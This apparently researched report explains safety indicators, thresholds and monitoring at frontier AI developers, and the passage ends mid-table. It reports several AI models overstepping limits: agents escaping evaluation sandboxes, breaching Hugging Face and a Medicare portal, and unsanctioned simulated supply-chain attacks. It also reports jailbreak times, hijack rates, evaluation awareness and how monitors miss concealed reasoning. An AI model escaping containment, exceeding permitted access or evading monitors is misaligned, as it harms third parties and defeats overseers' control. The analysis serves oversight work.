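# Safety indicators and reporting dashboards at frontier AI developers

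## What is a safety indicator, and who uses one?

A safety indicator is a quantity, measured or judged, that somebody tracks because it bears on how much risk an AI system poses or how well people control that risk. Two examples are the share of hacking exercises that a model completes and the number of hours an expert needs to get past the model's safeguards. Risk managers would call the first a key risk indicator and the second a key control indicator, terms that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also applies to AI companies. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, keep records of what it does in use, and ask specialists for their judgement. Few of the people who must decide whether to release or regulate a model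 could read all of that material, so developers reduce it to safety indicators.

An indicator can be a number or a qualitative rating, such as "high", "C+" or amber. A threshold is a value, or a condition in words, at which someone has committed to act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. A safety dashboard is a regularly updated display or report that shows several indicators together for a particular audience. It may be a monitoring team's screen, two pages in a board's papers or a public website.

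Most indicators come from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it will do at each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, and nine of them set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one. A system card is a report published with a model that gives the developer's test results and safety judgements. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers training data, safeguards, threat modelling, and biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Both documents are self-reported, since the developer writes the framework, does much of the testing and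 awards the rating.

### One risk, five kinds of indicator

Safety indicators can describe five things: what a model can do (capability), what it tends to do when nothing stops it (propensity), how well safeguards hold, whether the company follows its own process, and what harm has occurred. Misuse of a model for hacking is a useful example because evidence of all five kinds emerged in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured models' capability with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. The models started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.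 AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as it notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). No security team watched the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). All of these conditions favoured the models. But AISI thinks the models could do even better with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, as it wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. So even for capability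 alone, one model has more than one score, and testers don't all mean the same thing by "hardened".

A model that can break into a network will not necessarily do so unasked, so that tendency needs its own test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cyber exercise that AISI ran in a world simulated by other AI models, so that nothing GPT-6 Astra did touched a real system. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks to see what the model would attempt by itself. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

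OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. Its staff took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a honeypot, an easier but illegitimate target, beside them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Strictly, neither test concerns misuse, since no human asked for the attack, but the harm to a victim would be much the same.

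The public versions of these models carry safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests. One measure of their strength is how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes and later several hours. They needed six hours for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the weakness, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) treats this gap as the central failing of the arrangement. Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted what they refuse, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

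Process indicators concern the company's staff and systems more than the model. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then tightened its rules. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The share of alerts that staff handle in time would be a process indicator, and so would the share of computing jobs that meet the new security standard. A company could score perfectly on both even if its rules were bad. In August, OpenAI said that some of the work on Astra met the standard and that a significant number of workloads remained paused, but it gave no count, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run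 on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Other indicators count harmful incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and got into a real organisation's systems, or about one in every 47,000 runs by the company's own count, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to count. In November 2026 an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions cut off millions of benefit claimants from many online services, and days later the government had still not disclosed who was behind it, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The attack can't be counted against any developer until somebody establishes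 which model the attackers used, if they used a frontier model at all.

These figures cannot be converted to a common scale, and a reader needs both to judge the risk. Twelve successes out of twelve on Zero Energy would matter less if the model's safeguards took experts months to defeat, and a six-hour jailbreak would hardly matter if the model could not hack.

### Early warnings, late counts and measurement error

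Leading indicators change before harm occurs, while lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already occurred. For a driver, tyre tread depth is a leading indicator and the number of crashes is a lagging one. For an AI model, capability scores are leading indicators and incident counts are lagging ones. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor and not an official position, illustrates the difference. It records the model's potential for serious harm when nobody had reported any from its release.

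Lagging indicators record real events, but only after they happen. This is a severe weakness for the dangers that safety frameworks cover, because the harm from a biological attack, for example, might be irreversible and leave little chance to learn from the first case. Leading indicators are available before the harm occurs, but using them means assuming that a change in the test score reflects a change in the danger.

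Whether to believe an indicator depends on two separate properties, reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement or rating stays the same when it is repeated or when another person makes it. Kitchen scales are reliable if they show the same weight each time for the same bag of flour. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people say it captures. Every examiner may give a written driving exam the same mark, even if that mark reveals little about whether the candidate can handle a car in the rain.

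AI tests can fail on either count. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, nineteen days after publishing them, because the evaluation had been misconfigured. That reliability problem is easy to fix. The conflict between the two propensity results is harder to resolve, because each percentage might well be much the same if the test were repeated. OpenAI's honeypot test involves two planted targets in unusually difficult exercises, and the company warns that a zero there does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. AISI's percentage counts completed attacks, so it probably rises with a model's skill as well as its inclination to attack. AISI says its test's main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Neither figure, nor their average, cleanly measures a model's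 tendency to hack without permission.

### Four readers and their decisions

Safety staff and release committees use indicators to decide whether a training run may continue and whether a model may advance to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each advance, from research in sealed environments to use by employees and then to release to customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision. These readers need raw details quickly, including the alert, the transcript, and the exact prompt that got past the safeguards.

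The board is responsible for the company as a whole and must decide whether to accept management's view that the remaining risk is tolerable. It needs far fewer measures than the staff do, but it must be able to compare them over time. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides this oversight.

Governments decide whether to regulate, investigate or warn, and auditors decide whether a developer's figures are credible. Both need to know how the developer obtained each figure and on which version of the model. AISI lacked this information for the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. Governments also use indicators to advise organisations. After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

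Members of the public decide whether to use a product and how far to trust its maker. NBC Los Angeles reported in *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* that OpenAI had set up a web page of test results for them, called the "safety evaluations hub." OpenAI described the page as a "snapshot" and promised to update it periodically. A Tom's Guide reviewer, in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, found a lot of information there that was not instantly clear.

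One dashboard could not serve all four. Staff who are repairing a safeguard need to see the working jailbreak, but printing it on a public page would help attackers. They also need information at different speeds, and a 30-minute alert is useless in a quarterly board paper. Shortening a report can also remove caveats. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, then mentions limits due to "evaluation awareness", the model's recognition that it is being tested. The same paragraph in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the brief version for general readers, ends before the sentence about those limits.

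### Who should receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information into three categories and gives each its own recipients. The examples below come from the paper's appendix on cybersecurity and its general list.

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training hardware and data-centre locations; known flaws in the software used | Government only |
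| Risks and harms | Results of hacking evaluations and penetration tests; reports of incidents and near misses | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Security standards and staff screening; monitoring; cases where procedures failed | Government, other developers, independent experts |

The division lets competitors learn about dangers without seeing each other's trade secrets. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture and training data. Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, and the reporting company's name could be removed from the copies they receive. Government recipients with good enough security would see the name. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. For example, a new alignment technique is both a commercial asset and a safety measure.

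Kolt and colleagues propose a design with precedents in aviation, health care and finance, but they report no trial of it at AI companies. It covers only what a company should report to trusted outsiders, who do not include the public, and it does not settle what the board should see. Its most awkward problem is that a developer that must disclose the results of its safety tests may choose to test less rigorously. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith. They leave open whether a report should be due a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model reaches a threshold, which they expect to be harder to define.

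## How do developers choose what to measure?

Risk managers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power start with a harm and work back to something they can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI. The developer names a harm, writes out the steps that would lead to it, and picks a key risk indicator (KRI) for a step that AI makes easier. It sets a threshold for the KRI according to how much risk is tolerable. It then picks a key control indicator (KCI) for its safeguards and works out the value the KCI must reach once the model crosses the threshold. In practice, most companies describe their thresholds in words, and few explain how they arrived at them.

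### From a harm to a threshold

The method depends on a risk tolerance, the most risk that society is willing to accept. Ideally, it is a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too. No regulator had done so when they wrote, so they ask developers to state their own.

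The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the steps fit together. A developer fears that criminals will use its model to attack a company and cause more than $1 billion of damage. It decides to tolerate one extra attack of this size per century. Ten criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, and each group has to break in, take control of the network and destroy the backups. Without AI, their chances of success at these stages are 20%, 5% and 10%, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. At ten attempts a year, one attack succeeds per century.

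The model would help the criminals most with taking control of the network, so the developer builds simulated networks to test it on. The key risk indicator (KRI) is the share of these networks that the model can take over. Experts estimate how much a model with a given score would raise the criminals' chance of success above 5%. The key control indicator (KCI) is the share of criminal groups that the safeguards prevent from using the model to take over a network.

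| Model's score (KRI) | Criminals' chance of taking control | Extra attacks per century without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop (KCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1 | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 4 | 75% |
| 60% | 50% | 9 | 89% |

*All figures are invented.*

A model that scores 40% raises the criminals' chance of taking control from 5% to 25%. Successful attacks then rise from one to five per century. The safeguards have to stop three of every four groups to cut the four extra attacks to the one that the developer tolerates. A model that scores 20% or less needs no safeguards against this scenario, so 20% is the first threshold.

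A developer can also start with its safeguards and calculate the highest score it can allow the model. If the best available safeguards stop only 75% of groups, the developer must keep the model's score at or below 40%. Campos and colleagues expect this situation to be common. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so a model's capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

The experts' estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. If a score of 40% gives criminals a 50% chance of taking control, rather than the estimated 25%, safeguards that stop 75% of groups would let through more than two extra attacks per century, over twice the tolerance. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. They concede that it is still hard to quantify how test scores relate to real-world risk, and their example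 of a complete KRI and KCI pair is fictional.

A developer usually needs more than one KCI. The safeguards in the example are useless if criminals steal the model and run it themselves, so the developer also needs a containment KCI, such as a security level that outside auditors have confirmed. For safeguards on a model in use, Campos and colleagues suggest counting successful jailbreaks per month. They add a third kind of KCI for models capable enough to cause harm by themselves, because the developer then needs positive evidence that the model won't. One example is the share of the model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer.

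A developer can use parts of the method without calculating probabilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, sets its cyber threshold at the point where an AI attack costs no more than hiring human experts. METR takes this to mean a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. A company would need strong protection against theft before developing such a model, and identity checks on users of its advanced hacking features before releasing it. METR warns that these measures may not be enough. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds a "yellow line", an early warning before the "red line" of intolerable risk, so that the developer has time to prepare safeguards.

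### Which risks companies track

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common dangers in companies' frameworks, according to METR. The table below draws on METR's December 2025 comparison for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), and xAI has published a framework that took effect in June (xAI, 2026). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

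| Developer | Risks tracked | Form of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two levels of capability, described in words |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Three tiers described in words, with none for manipulation |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN; cyber operations; AI research and development | Capabilities described in words, with required safeguards |
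| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | The minimum capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | How far the model would "uniquely enable" a listed attack scenario |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Unspecified acceptance criteria with a safety margin |

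Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, while OpenAI keeps both of its frameworks in force. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and uses the newer framework to explain how it meets legal requirements.

OpenAI's newer list matches xAI's because both companies follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats the same four risks as a minimum. The Code also calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI nevertheless has no tier for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its document is a public summary, so the full version may contain more.

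Several other risks have weak indicators or none. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory too, except those for self-improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment but does not tie them to any level of acceptable risk. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risk outside a classified setting.

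A company's selection rules can also keep a risk off its list. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It puts dangers it can't yet test well in separate "research categories", which include models copying themselves to other computers and deliberately underperforming on tests. The rule is practical because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it, but a danger that is hard to test can still be serious.

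### xAI's numeric limits

xAI took a different approach for most of a year. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* with two numeric limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. In December, xAI (2025) revised the document and kept both limits.

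xAI also named four public tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work, and WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. In BioLP-bench, a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, while Cybench has 40 hacking challenges. xAI set no limit for any of them. An earlier draft had contained limits on capability, but xAI removed them from the final version. By then its Grok 4 model had already exceeded the draft's cyber limits, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

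Part of xAI's reasoning followed the risk-management method. The company named a harm (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage) and listed five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, at which its filters should block help. It did not show why an answer rate of 1 in 20 would keep the risk of that harm acceptably low.

Outsiders can more easily show that a company has broken a numeric limit than a vague one such as "an acceptable level of honesty". A week after publishing its safety framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above the framework's limit of 50%. xAI argued that the result raised no serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding, but the framework contained no exception for coding models. *AI Lab Watch*, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices,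 pointed out the breach in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

The same post makes a strong case that MASK was the wrong thing to measure. In one MASK exercise, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model also gets the same question without the role. If its two answers differ, the test counts a lie. The result may show how readily a model puts its instructions ahead of the truth, but xAI used it to judge the risk of losing control of an AI system. A model with hidden goals could behave honestly throughout the test to win trust. Even for honesty, 50% is a lenient limit, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time.

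xAI's limit of 1 in 20 applied to something closer to the danger, but xAI did not specify whether it covered users who try to get around the safeguards, which makes a large difference. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. Someone with a universal jailbreak would usually succeed on the first try.

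The choice of test can also change how safe a model appears. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model wrongly complied with 0% of harmful requests in ordinary chat and at most 2% when users attempted a jailbreak. It would have looked almost perfectly safe under a limit on chat refusals alone. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks that a model carries out as an agent, the figure was 30%. On AgentDojo, attempts to hijack the model succeeded 33% of the time. All of these figures are xAI's own.

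xAI dropped both limits in June 2026, and its current framework names no benchmarks. The company still runs many of them. The contents of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) include the virology test, WMDP and a revised version of MASK, though not Cybench. Readers can compare these scores with those of earlier models, but they no longer have a published limit to hold them against. Dropping MASK as a release criterion was reasonable given its flaws. Replacing it with no number at all was a loss.

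### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, which developed the method of Campos and colleagues, has used it to judge companies' frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions that count equally. Each criterion is scored from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary).

| Company | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
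|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 26% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 32% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 17% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 23% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 22% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 11% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 21% | 22% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 11% | 14% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
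| Magic | 14% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. Its lowest score, 39%, would be on risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that covers indicators and thresholds.

No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight companies scored 10% or less for setting numeric thresholds for key risk indicators, and ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers. No company showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk at a given threshold within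 its tolerance, although Google DeepMind earned half marks for explaining its choice of security levels.

Scores on KCIs were no better. Eight companies scored zero on indicators for whether a capable model is safe in itself, and none scored above 10% on numeric targets for safeguards against misuse. SaferAI's researchers write that no company specifies such a target. This seems inconsistent with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, which was a numeric target for a safeguard, although xAI did not tie it to any level of capability.

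These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly. A company could also score well by setting a threshold that is precise but dangerously high. SaferAI wrote the standard it applied and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the ones they doubt.

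### Why no test is best at everything

Developers want tests that are valid, cheap, quick and hard to game, and that leave room for scores to rise as models improve, but these aims often conflict.

Cheap and quick tests tend to be less valid. A developer can run a multiple-choice test such as WMDP repeatedly during training, but a correct answer about a virus is weak evidence that the model could help someone grow one. A human uplift study provides better evidence because researchers compare what people can do with and without the model's help. But it takes much longer, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the results arrive.

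Developers usually compromise by using light tests for screening and more intensive ones for important decisions. METR's template calls for light, possibly automated tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles, and for a full assessment before release. OpenAI begins with tests that it can run at scale, then considers evidence such as attacks by human experts and resource-intensive evaluations by outside organisations. This approach works only if the screening tests rarely miss a dangerous model.

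Making a safety test public makes it easier to game. Outsiders can repeat a public test and compare companies, but its questions can leak into training data, and a developer can train a model to score well without making it safer. Keeping the questions private avoids the leak, but then outsiders can't judge how realistic they are. In 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 answered about 0% or 1% of the harmful queries in its own collection. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that around that time the model still complied with a plain request for how to make the nerve agent sarin, and suggests that xAI's collection may have contained only queries in which the user openly stated a wish to do harm.

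Leaving room for higher scores can make a test less useful for detecting when a model reaches the threshold. A very hard hacking test will stay informative for years, but a model that fails it may already be good enough to help ordinary criminals. A test set at the level of ordinary criminals would detect this, but would stop being informative soon afterwards.

### When every new model passes

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run of Zero Energy, the AISI hacking simulation, so the success rate cannot show whether the model's successor is more capable.

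Saturation is a particular problem for tests that developers use to rule out a danger. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology probably can't guide a beginner through making a virus, but one that answers them all correctly might be able to, or might only know the textbook. OpenAI acknowledges that on some of its tests, a low score helps to show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. Once every new model scores highly on such a test, the results no longer help developers rule out the danger.

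The developer can then build a harder test or gather slower evidence, such as an uplift study. It can also assume that the model is dangerous, as OpenAI has done when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence that it had. This is the cautious choice, but it may restrict harmless uses, and it does not measure how far past the threshold the model is. The least cautious response is to drop the limit that models have exceeded without replacing it.

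xAI's frameworks illustrate how quickly an argument from inability can expire. In December 2025, xAI wrote that outside tests put its models below the hacking ability of a human professional, and it relied on the models' basic training to refuse criminal requests. Six months later, xAI wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. It now lists filters and monitoring among its defences against cyber misuse.

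When a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable of harm, its case for safety rests on the safeguards, so key control indicators (KCIs) matter more than key risk indicators (KRIs). Campos and colleagues expected capability tests to become insufficient eventually, and in early 2025 they knew of no method that could give strong assurance about a dangerous model. Companies are therefore coming to depend on KCIs, the indicators for which they have published the fewest numeric targets.

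## What do developers track inside the company?

No AI developer is known to have published a complete internal safety dashboard. This section draws on companies' partial disclosures and researchers' proposals. OpenAI has disclosed the most about monitoring, largely in accounts of what went wrong after its agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Other developers may track the same or better indicators without publishing them. The disclosures mainly cover how well a company monitors its own models and how much of its research those models now do.

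### What the monitors cover

Developers monitor their models during training and use because tests before release miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Before restoring limited access, it also began to monitor whole trajectories (the full series of steps a model takes on a task).

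Coverage is the share of a model's activity that is monitored, and it depends heavily on what the company counts as activity. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. But the July attack on Hugging Face began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer does not intend), according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The March figure could be accurate and still not reflect this gap, because it covered coding agents in everyday use, not evaluations.

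A small percentage can also represent a large number of sessions. If a company's agents ran a hypothetical 20 million sessions, monitoring that missed 0.1% of them would leave 20,000 unwatched.

OpenAI has since widened its coverage in stages. In August it extended monitoring to all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that this added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. By late October the system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In November OpenAI claimed to monitor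 its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, but it gave no percentage.

OpenAI also measures monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because full coverage is of little use if the monitors can't interpret what they see. A model that writes "I will cheat" in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing it down. If a new model stopped writing such things, there would be fewer alerts, and a dashboard that showed only alerts would make the model look safer. OpenAI proposes hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the monitors, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models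 safer*.

### From escape to shutdown

Time to detection runs from the start of an incident to the first alert. Time to human response runs from that alert until a person starts investigating. Neither includes the time it takes to stop the activity, which can be much longer than both.

OpenAI's best-documented example is from 20 September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began dealing with it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this run, the response took about five times the limit.

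Even so, this was far quicker than OpenAI's responses earlier in the year.

| Incident | First noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | 11 August, 54 days later | OpenAI informs the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after finding out |
| Agents breach Hugging Face, July | Related warning signs in late May and on 27 June | The evaluation continues |
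| Model in training reaches the internet, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | A person responds after 3 minutes; the run ends about 2.5 hours later |

The Medicare dates come from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. While looking for information about public spending on medicines, the agent opened both public and non-public files. Australian authorities said it had not accessed any individual's personal data. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its models' past activity, so no live alert had led to a timely response.

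The Hugging Face case shows why time to detection is not enough to judge a developer's safety monitoring. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool then raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation went ahead. An indicator that measured only the time to the first alert would have counted the June warning as a success. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but ended up in contact, and about 700 that joined the attack.

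OpenAI has since worked on the last step, stopping the model. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that gives each research job an identification number and checks whether the job may continue when it asks a model for output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of the service receiving an instruction to stop it. If Control Room goes down, every request is refused.

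The 35 seconds begin only after a person decides to intervene or a monitor triggers an intervention. Control Room could shorten a delay like the one after the failed shutdown in September, but it could not have helped with the Medicare portal, because OpenAI did not know for weeks that there was anything to stop. The company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a shutdown, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. It also has not published independent test results.

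Readers also need to check when the timing starts for each time-based metric. OpenAI's August target was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being surfaced. A monitor could meet that target every time and still send alerts hours late if concerns took hours to surface.

### Replaying the July incident

In October 2026 OpenAI ran its current monitors over the recorded activity of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, to measure how much its monitoring had improved. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to step in well before the agents reached outside services.

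The replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded them after the attack and tested them on events it already knew about. Some of the improvement also comes from turning on the monitors for misaligned behaviour, which had been off in July.

A replay can't show how agents would respond to being watched or interrupted, because the recording stays the same whatever the monitors do. It also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that flagged every session would have caught the July agents earlier, but staff would soon have ignored it. The replay ends with the alert, and the June warning shows that an alert does not necessarily stop anything. Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

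The September breach is better evidence because it was a real incident that OpenAI had not planned. But it was only one case, and the company's later analysis found other occasions when agents had reached outside services by a similar route. According to Mediafax, the monitors had not given all of them the expected severity. In some cases, the review process concluded that an agent had not got out because it had not found the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. The review should have checked whether the agent had crossed the boundary, regardless of what it found.

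In a stronger test, outsiders would stage attacks that OpenAI's monitoring team had never seen, against monitors whose settings were fixed in advance. The results would be the share of attacks the monitors caught (the detection rate) and the number of false alarms over the same period. OpenAI already tests containment in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models try to escape its research systems.

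### False alarms and missed cases

"False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless activity that a monitor flags or the share of alerts triggered by harmless activity. Because dangerous behaviour is rare, most alerts can be false even when the monitor flags very little of the harmless activity.

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions in a month, and 100 of those sessions contain a serious problem. A first monitor catches 95% of the problems and flags 1% of the harmless sessions. A second, more expensive monitor then checks every flagged session and keeps 95% of the real problems and 1% of the false alarms.

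| Stage | Problem sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of sessions with a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by first monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
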